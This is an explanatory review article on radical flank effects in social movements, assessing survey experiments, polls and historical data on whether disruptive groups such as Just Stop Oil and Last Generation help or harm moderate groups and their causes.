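# Radical Flank Effects and Public Backlash Against Disruptive Protest

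## What a radical flank is and how its effects are measured

A radical flank is the part of a social movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the mainstream. The movement's moderate wing uses conventional, lawful tactics and asks for less. British climate activism in the early 2020s had both. Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation, campaigned by conventional means. Just Stop Oil, a newer group, started out with trespass and sabotage. Its members occupied oil depots and blockaded trucks (Waging Nonviolence, 2023), and in October 2022 its supporters threw soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. The two organisations shared some goals, including an end to new oil and gas licences, so Just Stop Oil was the radical flank mainly because of its tactics.

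A radical flank effect is a gain or loss that a movement's radical wing causes for its moderate wing. If people think better of Friends of the Earth, or give it more money, because Just Stop Oil makes it look reasonable, the effect is positive. If they lump the two together and trust Friends of the Earth less, it is negative. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*, an explainer from an American business school, describes the theory as largely about how radicals change outsiders' opinion of the moderates. It adds that radicals can also do harm by giving politicians and regulators who want to resist change an easy strawman. People can detest a radical group that helps its moderate allies, so a poll showing that most people dislike Just Stop Oil is weak evidence of its effect on Friends of the Earth.

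Backlash is a fall in support for a movement, its cause or its policies, caused by the movement's own protest. The activist's dilemma is the claim, which psychologists have tested in experiments, that the tactics that win the most publicity also lose the most support. Disruptive protest is protest that deliberately obstructs other people or organisations, whether or not it breaks the law. The term excludes violence, but the harm a protest does depends on more than whether it is violent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* repeats the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's point that a lawful strike by ambulance workers, or a roadblock on an important highway, may have worse consequences than minor vandalism.

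### Where the idea came from

The American feminist and political scientist Jo Freeman used the phrase "radical flank" in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975) for the more revolutionary women's groups, "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable". But she had already warned that "reformist" and "radical" were misleading labels in *The Women's Liberation Movement* (1971), an article republished by the CWLU Herstory Project.

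The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in the 1980s. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988), he argued that militant Black activists had helped the civil rights movement, contrary to the common belief that they had damaged it by provoking a backlash among whites. His evidence was chiefly the donations that moderate organisations received. His later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, allows for harm as well as benefit. It also brings in third parties outside the movement, who matter because Haines defines a group as radical or moderate by how much legitimacy the relevant outside audiences grant to its aims, rhetoric and tactics.

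A group can therefore move from one wing to the other without changing anything it does. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, notes Haines's observation that people once considered the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People radical, but that it came to look moderate when more radical groups appeared. Haines ranked seven organisations from moderate (the National Urban League) to radical (the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee). Morgan found it unclear how he had chosen them, and pointed out that he left out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although their appeal was part of his argument. Researchers decide where the flank begins, and a different choice could change the result.

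Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, count a group as a radical flank if it goes further than the moderates in its tactics, in its political demands, or in its beliefs, language and unwillingness to compromise. Their experiments vary only the tactics, so a finding about people who harass passers-by may not hold for people who politely demand the abolition of an industry.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

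Much of the quarrel over whether protest "works" comes from people measuring different things. Studies report effects on at least these:

- Approval of the protesters: what people think of the group that sat in the road.
- Support for moderate groups, which researchers measure by asking whether people would donate or join, or by counting money that actually arrived. Many psychologists also measure identification, meaning how far an observer feels similar or connected to the protesters, because they think it drives the rest.
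- Support for the cause or its policies. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, a questionnaire from polling about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, has items on ending new fossil fuel exploration, refusing new oil and gas licences and paying for home insulation, each on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". It does this before introducing either organisation.
- Salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds. Pollsters often ask for the country's most important problems.
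- Actual policy: a law passed, a licence refused, a company decision reversed.

Different measures of a radical flank's effects can give very different results. In an invented case, a group blocks a city's ring road every morning for a week to demand a low-emission zone, which would charge the dirtiest vehicles for entering the centre. A polling firm surveys residents the week before and the week after.

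| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the group that blocked the road | 40% | 25% |
| Would support a moderate clean-air charity | 30% | 33% |
| Favour the low-emission zone | 55% | 55% |
| Name air pollution as one of the city's most important problems | 6% | 18% |
| Council has adopted the zone | No | No |

Approval of the protesters fell by 15 points and salience rose by 12. These results are compatible. A driver who sat in the queue for two hours and then heard a week of radio phone-ins about exhaust fumes has reason to dislike the group and to think about air quality, but no reason to change his mind about the zone.

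Whether the protest helped depends on what was blocking the zone. In this city, a majority already wanted the zone and the council was ignoring them, so the campaign probably needed attention most, and getting it may have been worth the damage to the group's reputation. If 55% had opposed the zone, the same attention could have done more to organise its opponents. Approval of the protesters matters most when the group needs its own recruits and donors, or when dislike of the group spreads to the rest of the movement.

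Measures of salience need careful interpretation. An article by a protest researcher in the Big Issue cites a 2,000% rise in Google searches for "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" in 2019, with spikes around major acts of civil disobedience. Hardly anyone had used these terms before, so a small absolute rise would produce a very large percentage increase. A spike shows that people looked something up, but they may have done so out of irritation. A commentary in The Journal, an Irish news site, similarly notes that press coverage does not necessarily lead to donations or support.

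A legislature can also change policy while public opinion stays the same. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) follows the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s as it sought an Equal Legal Rights Amendment, and concludes that conflict between groups within a movement can help activists by fuelling a radical flank effect. Its evidence concerns that political goal rather than public opinion.

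Dasch and colleagues attribute some of the contradictions in the literature to this variety of outcomes. Their review includes two compatible findings, that a radical campaign against fossil fuels improved the media framing of the climate debate and that the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage.

### How researchers estimate an effect

A researcher who says that a radical flank caused a gain has to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe Britain in the same month both with and without Just Stop Oil. Research designs differ in what they substitute for the missing case.

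In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly assigned groups different descriptions of a protest and compare their answers. For the British half of their work, Dasch and colleagues recruited 535 people through an online panel and kept 485 after screening. Each read a made-up newspaper article about two groups, PlanetVeg and SuperGreens, protesting against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. In one version both groups were peaceful, and in another both were violent. In the third, PlanetVeg was peaceful, but SuperGreens members harassed people and their demonstration left a security guard injured. The description of PlanetVeg was identical in the first and third versions, so any difference in how readers judged it had to come from SuperGreens' behavior or from chance. The researchers then asked participants about joining protests, giving money and sharing posts.

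PlanetVeg gained support from the contrast. In a parallel American experiment with 455 people and an anti-fracking movement, the clearer result was that the radicals lost support when they were presented alongside a moderate group. The same team used the same design in both experiments, so the different results suggest that the details of the story matter a good deal.

Random assignment provides the best available evidence that the description caused the difference, but the experiment is weaker on nearly everything else. Participants reported what they intended to do for a group that does not exist, minutes after reading about it. The team removed anyone who spent under 15 seconds on the article, which is sensible in a laboratory, but many people encounter a real protest for less time than that. Even without a radical flank, PlanetVeg appeared alongside a second, peaceful group, so the experiment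 measures the effect of replacing a peaceful partner with a violent one. Activists usually want to know the effect of adding a radical group where there was none.

Before-and-after polling questions people before and after a real protest, with no randomly assigned comparison group. Researchers did this with 1,415 members of the British public around Just Stop Oil's blockades of the M25, the motorway that circles London, in November 2022. They surveyed the same people both times, so a change in the sample could not be mistaken for a change in opinion. Support for climate policies rose between the two surveys, but COP27, that year's United Nations climate summit, was taking place at the same time, and the researchers attributed the rise largely to coverage of the summit. Such polling can show that opinion changed and can rule out a large, immediate collapse in support, but it is hard to tell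 from it what caused the change.

One partial remedy is to check whether people who became more aware of the protest changed more than others. This helps separate the protest's effect from that of a summit everybody heard about, but awareness isn't randomly assigned, and people who follow climate news may have been growing more supportive of Friends of the Earth anyway. Surveys can also end too early. After an earlier wave of British climate protests began on 1 April, the last survey went out on 19 April, so it could not have detected a backlash that took a month to build.

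A natural experiment uses chance variation in real protests to estimate their effect. The usual example is rain, which keeps some people at home and is unrelated to a town's politics once researchers account for the local climate. Suppose, using invented figures, that towns with a dry protest day had 10 marchers per 1,000 residents and wet towns had 6, and that support for the movement later stood at 51% in the dry towns and 49% in the wet ones. Dividing the 2-point gap in support by the gap of 4 marchers gives half a point of support for each extra marcher per 1,000 residents. This estimate is valid only if rain changed opinion through the protest and in no other way. Because weather mostly changes how many people turn up, the method estimates the effect of a bigger march, and researchers can learn little from it about the effect of tactics such as gluing oneself to a road.

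Researchers can also measure a protest's effect when it happens unexpectedly during a survey, because people interviewed the day before and the day after should otherwise differ only by chance. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the city's anti-austerity movement. Such events provide convincing evidence about the place and week in which they occur, but researchers cannot make them happen.

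Historical datasets allow comparisons across many campaigns. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with sweeping aims such as toppling a regime, and asked whether those with an armed group alongside them succeeded more often. They found no general pattern, though their case studies showed both helpful and harmful effects. An average effect near zero could mean that armed flanks did nothing, or that they helped some campaigns and harmed others. People may also take up arms because the peaceful campaign is already failing, which would make the armed flank look more harmful than it was. Unlike surveys, datasets and archival histories can show whether a movement got what it wanted. But they depend on surviving records, and Haines had to estimate or leave out a good part of the income he was counting.

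### Why the ethics of civil disobedience needs these estimates

The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience, from the political philosopher John Rawls, is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. Rawls thought it justified only against serious and long-standing injustice, as a last resort, and in coordination with other minorities who have similar grievances. Many writers add a test of success. In the strong form reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disobedience needs a high probability of producing positive change, because only such change can justify exposing society to division and the risk of further lawbreaking. Anyone who accepts this test needs to estimate a road blockade's effects before judging it, and has to say which effects count. Suber (1999), in *Civil Disobedience*, lists publicising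 a cause, appealing to the public's conscience and forcing officials to negotiate among the possible purposes of disobedience. These correspond roughly to salience, support and policy, so a blockade might pass the test on salience and fail it on support. Some philosophers reject the test, replying that disobedience can seem most justified when the situation looks hopeless and the government will not listen, or that it may be worth doing for the reprieve it brings, as when people who cling to trees delay the felling of a forest. The argument from reprieve still relies on an estimate of effects, but a much easier one, such as a count of the trees left standing.

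## The case that radical groups raise support for moderate ones

An article in Waging Nonviolence (2022), a website sympathetic to activists, calls the case for radical flanks "fairly intuitive" because supporting Friends of the Earth seems quite reasonable to someone who has just seen a group that looks extreme. Herbert Haines went further in his 1988 book, writing that "the turmoil which the militants created was indispensable to black progress". Radical groups could produce such a benefit through contrast or bargaining, and the two mechanisms need different kinds of evidence.

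### Contrast and bargaining

People judge a group partly by comparing it with similar groups they have in mind, so a charity that runs petitions looks milder to someone who has just read about activists smashing windows. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) explains how this contrast raises support. Onlookers who see the radical group rate the moderate one as less extreme than before. Because most people think of themselves as reasonable, they then feel more similar to the moderates and support them more. The opposite can also happen through assimilation, in which onlookers' bad impression of the radicals spreads to every group that seems to belong with them. A radical flank improves the moderates' reputation when contrast outweighs assimilation.

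Companies can also look moderate by contrast with others. When BP acknowledged in 1997 that humans were changing the climate, it looked moderate partly because Exxon still rejected the idea. The protest researcher Sam Nadel makes a broader claim in the Big Issue, writing that extreme groups "shift the political centre". If they do, public opinion on climate policy should change, as well as opinion of moderate groups such as Friends of the Earth.

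Radical groups can help moderate ones bargain even if public opinion doesn't change. A company or government that faces disruption can often end it, or look as if it is trying to, by making a deal with a group that asks for less and behaves predictably. Employers and governments accepted trade unions partly to head off workers who wanted control of production. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supplies chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help.

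Devashree Gupta, a political scientist, modelled this kind of bargaining as a game in 2002. The moderates first decide whether to separate themselves clearly from the radicals, and the government then decides whether to make concessions. If the government concedes, the gains go to the moderates alone if they have separated, and to the whole movement if they have stayed close to the radicals. A strong government that refuses can repress everybody, whatever the moderates chose. If a weak government refuses, moderates who stayed close share in the movement's victory, while those who broke away lose ground as the movement radicalises. Breaking with the radicals therefore benefits moderates only if the government concedes.

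In a comment on research by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, a climate activist from Singapore said they had expected officials to do more if they had to deal with protesters as well as polite advocates. Even a solo protest in Singapore needs police approval, so standing alone in the street with a sign counts as radical there. In early 2020 the country had a $5 carbon tax and no firm date for reaching net zero emissions. After a public controversy and a year of organising, the government adopted a 2050 target and an $80 tax. Many other governments tightened their climate targets in the same period, so this is weak evidence that the protests mattered.

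Survey experiments can test the contrast mechanism because it concerns what people think. The bargaining mechanism would show up in meetings, contracts and concessions, which participants in an online study do not grant. Money given to real organisations could reflect either mechanism.

### Donations to the civil rights movement

Haines's 1984 paper, *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights: 1957-1970*, tested a prediction of the backlash theory. If militants had turned white Americans against the movement as a whole, moderate organisations should have received less money from outside supporters as the militants became more prominent. Haines compiled figures for this outside income, which he called exogenous, and found that the moderates received more as the radicals emerged. His 1988 book presented income figures for 1952 to 1970.

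Some of the radicals in this history were nonviolent. Social Change Lab's summary of Haines gives Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as an example of a more radical organisation that brought white donations to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). King's organisation, which was committed to nonviolence, ranked fifth of the seven on Haines's scale, counting from the moderate end.

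According to Morgan's review in Southern Changes, 46 percent of the outside income in Haines's data is estimated or missing. King's organisation and the Congress of Racial Equality, both among the more radical groups, would not give Haines their complete financial records. The gaps weaken his main claim less than the percentage suggests, because that claim concerns the moderate organisations, and his records for them were fairly thorough. But they make any claim about the movement's total income much less certain, since income could have fallen elsewhere while it rose at the NAACP.

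Even a perfect record of the moderates' income would not show why people gave. White sympathy for civil rights grew during these years, and televised police attacks on peaceful marchers probably drew donations from people who were not comparing organisations. When the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality embraced Black Power in 1966, some of their white supporters left and could easily have given to the NAACP or the National Urban League instead. That would be a true radical flank effect, because the radicals would have caused the moderates' gain, but the movement's total income need not have risen.

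Government and foundation money is also hard to interpret, for a different reason. Washington launched large anti-poverty programmes in the mid-1960s, and an organisation like the Urban League, which helped people find work, was a natural recipient. Officials may have preferred to fund it because they feared riots, as the bargaining mechanism predicts, or they may simply have needed someone to run job schemes.

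Causation could also run backwards. Simpson and colleagues point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is taking a growing share of attention and support. A researcher who looked only at the totals would then see radicals alongside well-funded moderates and credit the radicals for the funding. Nineteen years of annual figures from one country's movement cannot separate these possibilities. Haines's work is good evidence against the claim that Black militancy deprived moderate groups of money, but weaker evidence that militancy increased their funding.

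### Experiments on contrast

Simpson and colleagues ran two survey experiments to avoid reverse causation. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, and analysed answers from 1,116 people in an experiment on animal rights and 1,656 in one on climate change. Each participant read about two invented organisations. The first description varied at random, and the second, of a moderate group, was the same for everyone.

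The researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda separately, creating four versions of the group. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate agenda was to improve conditions on factory farms and reduce meat-eating, and the radical agenda was to end all human use of animals. The moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, while the radical ones were blocking traffic, keeping people out of meat companies' offices, throwing blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocating violence. The climate version replaced these with damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Most of these radical tactics go beyond disruptive protest as defined here, so the results are weak evidence of the effect of a peaceful road blockade.

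When the first group used radical tactics, participants in both experiments rated the moderate group's own tactics as less radical, although the description of those tactics had not changed, and identified with the moderates more. Support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale in the second. Willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its event, which the researchers measured only in the climate experiment, rose from 48.88 to 53.13.

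A radical agenda helped the moderate group much less than radical tactics did. It raised identification with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but it did not raise support in either experiment. Participants did notice the agenda. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda lowered support for the radicals by 1.93 points relative to a moderate one, while radical tactics lowered it by 0.95 points. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence about a group than mission statements, which organisations write to present themselves well. Their results suggest that a radical flank making extreme demands by lawful means would bring the moderates little benefit.

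In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when that group's agenda was moderate, and by 0.05 points when its agenda was radical. The climate experiment had the same pattern, with gains of 5.1 and 2.6 points out of 100. Both differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that contrast helps moderates most when onlookers see two groups that want similar things but disagree about how to get them.

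Simpson and colleagues then tested whether identification explained the gain, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Once they accounted for identification, radical tactics had no significant remaining effect on support, as the theory predicts. But they measured identification rather than manipulating it, so some participants may have felt similar to the moderates because they already supported them. Earlier research suggests that identification and support influence each other, and that identification has the stronger effect.

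A second analysis found signs of assimilation. Participants who read about radical tactics expected other people to approve more of the moderate group. When the researchers controlled for that belief, the effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates turned negative. Some of the radicals' bad reputation seems to have rubbed off on the moderates, but the contrast effect was large enough to hide it. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which the researchers warn favours contrast. Someone who hears about a violent action in March and a charity's petition in June may remember only that climate activists are violent. Politicians and newspapers that oppose a movement can encourage this by presenting its groups as one, which nobody did in the experiments.

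Party loyalty made no detectable difference. Republicans supported the moderate groups less than Democrats did, but radical tactics moved both in the same direction.

Dasch and colleagues independently tested the same idea in two student projects in 2021, before Simpson and colleagues had published. Their radical groups were also violent. In the British experiment, support for the peaceful food campaigners rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when their partner group was violent. In the American experiment, on fracking, it rose from 3.56 to 3.83, a difference too small to rule out chance.

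The table gives each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, so that readers can compare results measured on different scales. The figures for the two Simpson experiments are the published difference divided by the published standard deviation.

| Experiment | People compared | Gain in support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights, US | 1,116 | 0.14 |
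| Simpson and colleagues, climate, US | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, university food, UK | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking, US | 305 | 0.16 (not significant) |

Dasch and colleagues' American result of 0.16 is almost exactly what Simpson and colleagues found, so it is not good evidence of a failure to replicate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, a study needs about 800 people in each of the groups it compares. The American experiment had about 150, too few to reliably distinguish a small gain from none. The British result is the outlier, and small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

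Sympathy for the cause may explain part of the difference. In the American data, people with strong environmental views supported the moderates about half a point more when the other group was violent, and people with weak environmental views showed no gain. The test of whether the two sets of respondents differed was inconclusive (p = 0.107, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine). But the British sample consisted almost entirely of sympathisers, with only 6.8% scoring at or below the midpoint of the scale. Dasch and colleagues also suggest that a shared past might make it harder for moderates to benefit from the comparison. Their American article told readers that the two groups had once been a single movement before splitting over tactics, and the British article did not.

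The largest experiment on the question found no evidence that extreme protests raise support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports this preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The protests ranged from a peaceful march and an office occupation to blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. If the researchers divided the sample evenly between the four protests and the control condition, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of the size that Simpson and colleagues reported. The French result therefore seriously weakens the claim that contrast with a radical group helps moderates everywhere. The American findings may depend on the American audience, or on participants reading about the two groups in quick succession.

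### Just Stop Oil on the M25

Social Change Lab tried to observe the effect during a real campaign, rather than in a laboratory experiment where people read two matched descriptions of protest groups. It studied Just Stop Oil's blockade of the M25, in which activists climbed the gantries above the motorway, usually one or two to a gantry, from 7 to 11 November 2022. The researchers knew the dates beforehand, so they could commission the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people on 4 November. Of these, 1,415 answered again between 14 and 21 November.

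The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Social Change Lab estimated that this meant 1.75 million more supporters nationwide. The researchers accept that COP27, the climate summit held in the same weeks, could explain both this rise and the larger rise in support for climate policies.

Their case for a radical flank effect rests instead on changes in awareness. Between the surveys, each extra point of growth in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil went with 0.14 points more identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points more support for it. Links this strong would each arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Comparing each person's answers over time accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a lifelong interest in the environment. But following the news unusually closely that fortnight could have raised both a person's awareness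 of Just Stop Oil and their support for Friends of the Earth.

Social Change Lab argues, reasonably, that general attention to climate news does not explain the gain for Friends of the Earth. If it did, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but that link was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Support therefore rose for the group but not for the policies, as contrast predicts. This does not settle the matter, because news coverage could affect feelings towards a familiar charity and views on oil licences differently.

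The published numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise the protests could explain. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying this by 0.09 gives a gain of about 0.02 points in support for Friends of the Earth, compared with an actual average rise of 0.06. Awareness of the protests therefore accounts for about a third of the increase, even if the link is entirely causal. The figure of 1.75 million people describes the whole change between the surveys, and the blockade probably caused much less than that.

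That estimate could be too low if the awareness question was a poor measure, and there are signs that it was. After the campaign, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but Social Change Lab told a reader who had doubted the figure that around 60% also claimed to have heard of organisations that did not exist. The reader suspected that the study had measured people's willingness to appear well informed about environmental groups. This problem affects changes in a person's answers less than the answers themselves, since someone who always exaggerates will do so in both surveys. Social Change Lab also notes that the questionnaire introduced the two organisations back to back. This may have created some of the contrast the survey was meant to measure, much as the experiments did. Questioning a fresh sample only after the protests would have shown how much the first interview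 influenced people.

The results also showed signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who identified with it weakly. This pattern was clear in comparisons between people who knew more and less about Just Stop Oil, but those groups differ in many other ways. In the more trustworthy analysis of changes between the surveys, the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the researchers call the trend weak. If the trend is real, a blockade could improve the standing of Friends of the Earth while hardening its opponents.

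*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Nature Sustainability*. It kept the central finding and described nonviolent radical action as a largely untapped resource for moderate climate groups. Brent Simpson, the second author, also led the American experiments, so the two teams were connected. The agreement between the two studies still counts because they used different methods.

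### Small effects and stated intentions

Sceptics can accept these findings and still doubt that they matter, because an effect of 0.14 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a randomly chosen person who read about moderate tactics about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Defenders can reply that participants read one short text about a group they had never heard of, while a national campaign reaches millions of people repeatedly. Repetition might enlarge the effect, but it might also bore people or give them time to start seeing the two groups as one. None of these studies followed anyone for longer than a few weeks.

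In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radicals by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24, so the two groups' combined support fell. Defenders would say that combined support is the wrong test, because the moderates lobby and negotiate, and the radicals never expected to be popular. This is persuasive only if disapproval of the radicals does not spread to the wider movement or its cause. Several studies suggest that the disapproval can stay limited to the radicals. Simpson and colleagues found no change in support for climate policies, or in willingness to eat less meat, after people read about radical tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar findings from Nylund and colleagues, who showed descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people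 in Britain. Blockades and spray paint alienated people from the activists but showed no sign of lowering support for the wider movement or for climate action. The French experiment, however, did find such a loss.

These results show that both the benefits and the harm are limited. In both Simpson experiments and the M25 study, the moderate group gained supporters, but support for the cause did not grow. The shift in the political centre that Nadel describes should have appeared in answers to the policy questions, but it did not.

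There is least evidence on what people do, as the experiments recorded only intentions. In the M25 study, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition, donate or take part in an event for Friends of the Earth, although Social Change Lab had found a rise in willingness to act around Just Stop Oil's April 2022 protests at oil depots. Haines's donation data are the only evidence on behaviour, and they have no comparison group. Comparing Friends of the Earth's weekly records of new members and gifts with the dates of the blockades would be a better test than another survey.

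How much this gap matters depends on how the moderates hope to win. One reader of the M25 study observed that if politicians act on what they believe the public wants, greater support in polls may be enough, even if the people polled never change their own behaviour. However, a charity that needs donations to pay its lobbyists cannot rely on greater support in polls.

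## The case that disruption turns the public against a movement

The M25 study and the American contrast experiments measured how radicals affect a moderate group. Critics of disruption think the greater harm is to the cause itself. They argue that most onlookers know little about a movement and judge it by the actions they see. A road blockade harms innocent drivers, so onlookers think it wrong. They stop identifying with the protesters and withdraw support from the group, then from its goals. Publicity makes this worse by exposing more people to the protest and putting them off. Sympathisers react much as everyone else does, so a movement can't rely on its own side to make up the loss.

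### Six American experiments

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested most of these steps in *The activist's dilemma*. Matthew Feinberg, a social psychologist at the University of Toronto, became curious about the question after protesters blocked his path on the Berkeley campus. He agreed with their cause but, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, struggled to sympathise with them afterwards. The team ran six experiments with a total of 3,399 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, and preregistered three of them.

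In six experiments, participants read accounts of protests whose tactics differed in how extreme they were, then said how much they supported the movement and whether they would join it at a future event. The movements included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. The extreme tactics included blocking highways, vandalising property and using inflammatory language. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less.

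In the animal rights experiment that Feinberg and Willer later ran with Simpson, the drop was 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. A peaceful blockade would probably cause a smaller drop than the tactics described in that experiment.

Extreme protest lost support even among people who shared the protesters' politics. Conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less after reading that they had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who caused a traffic jam to stop carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally. Feinberg told Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, that extreme anti-Trump protest even made study participants more willing to support Trump. This is a stronger result than a loss of support for the protesters, because people could have disliked the protesters without changing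 their view of Trump.

In all six experiments, the researchers traced the loss of support to weaker identification with the movement. In the last three, they tested a longer chain, in which observers judge the action immoral, feel less emotional connection to the movement, identify with it less and so support it less, and participants' answers fitted that order. But as in the contrast experiments, the researchers measured identification rather than manipulating it, so the evidence that extreme tactics reduce support is stronger than the evidence for the steps in between.

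The result also depends partly on the team's definition of "extreme" as protest that people perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. It is not surprising that participants disapproved of such protest on moral grounds. It is harder to predict which real protests people will see that way. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *The Activist's Dilemma*, Willer points out that civil rights marchers in the 1960s were highly disruptive and still won popular support. He also suggests that protesters may keep their moral standing when their opponent is plainly worse, as under a repressive dictatorship.

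Activists seem to expect the opposite of what the experiments found. The researchers surveyed 121 activists in a pilot study, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to use extreme tactics, which they believed would increase popular support. Some activists do knowingly accept unpopularity in return for attention, as a defender of blockades might argue, but many in this group apparently did not realize that extreme tactics could reduce support.

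Feinberg and colleagues studied only Americans, which left open whether Europeans would react the same way to climate protest. The large French experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* suggests that they do. Extreme protests lowered support for the activist group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the losses grew as the protests became more extreme. The paper is still a preprint, but its large, representative sample makes it the best evidence that backlash extends to the cause itself.

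### A blockade outside the transport ministry

Members of the German group Last Generation (Letzte Generation) repeatedly glued themselves to busy roads, which earned them the nickname *Klimakleber*, or climate gluers. On a Friday in May 2023 they blocked 12 major roads in Berlin during rush hour, and some drivers dragged or kicked them out of the way. In a survey experiment the following month, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025, *Worth the Risk?*) used a newspaper report that described a similar scene.

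Earlier experiments had compared blockades with demonstrations that also differed in size, location and legality, which made it hard to tell what people were objecting to. Joly and colleagues wrote three versions of a report about an unannounced climate protest near the Ministry of Transport in Berlin, keeping the rest of the story as constant as they could. In the control version, the protesters stood in a park next to the ministry. In the second, they blocked the adjacent street, and in the third, a driver also tried to drag one of them away. Each of the 1,700 participants read one version and rated the protesters' actions and demands from 1 (no support) to 11 (full support). They also rated several groups from −5 to +5, including Fridays for Future, the more moderate school-strike movement.

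| Version of the report | Support for the actions | Support for the demands | Feelings about Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest in the park | 8.0 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| Street blockade | 5.9 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Blockade with an attack on the activists | 5.6 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

Blocking the street lowered support for the protesters' actions by 2.1 points. Judging by the published standard errors, that is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, about four times the size of the benefit that Simpson and colleagues found for moderate groups. The driver's attack did not win back any sympathy, and among Green voters, the activists' most likely allies, it lowered approval of the actions further. The researchers kept the attack mild for ethical reasons, so a more brutal one might have had a different effect.

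Support for the demands barely changed, and none of the differences in the last two columns was statistically significant. Participants' likelihood of voting for each major party also stayed the same. Fridays for Future neither gained nor lost support, so the experiment produced no radical flank effect, positive or negative.

This is good evidence that a person can dislike a blockade and keep the same opinion of its aims, but the sample is a reason for caution. Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and a list of email addresses. According to their supplement, *Mass Obstruction, Vigilantism, and Public Support for Climate Activists*, 49% of the sample would have voted Green, 67% were men and 48% had a master's degree or equivalent. The pattern held when the researchers left out the Green voters, which is reassuring.

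The participants' feelings about Last Generation itself are more of a problem, averaging 0.2 after the park version and 0.1 after the blockade version. If reading about a blockade did not lower opinion even of a group famous for blockades, many participants had probably already made up their minds. Of those who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked a street. Joly and colleagues accept that the story participants read may have been too weak to displace images from earlier press coverage. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of one more story about a blockade in June 2023, and it could miss damage already done in the preceding months.

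The study also cannot rule out a small loss of support for the demands. The 95% confidence interval for the blockade's effect runs from a fall of 0.55 points to a rise of 0.24. A fall of 0.55 points is about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be sizeable by the standards of this literature.

### What the polls found in Germany and Britain

Polls can detect damage to a movement's support that built up before an experiment began. More in Common Germany, which researches social cohesion, found that support for the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023. Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves, Germans reject street blockades* adds that 85% of respondents disagreed with Last Generation's blockades and 8% sympathised. The share who thought climate protests often went too far rose from about half to 85%. In November 2022, Logan's *Majority of Germans condemn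 the protest methods of climate activists* reported a survey in which 81% condemned the activists' methods and 86% thought Last Generation was damaging the public's view of the climate movement.

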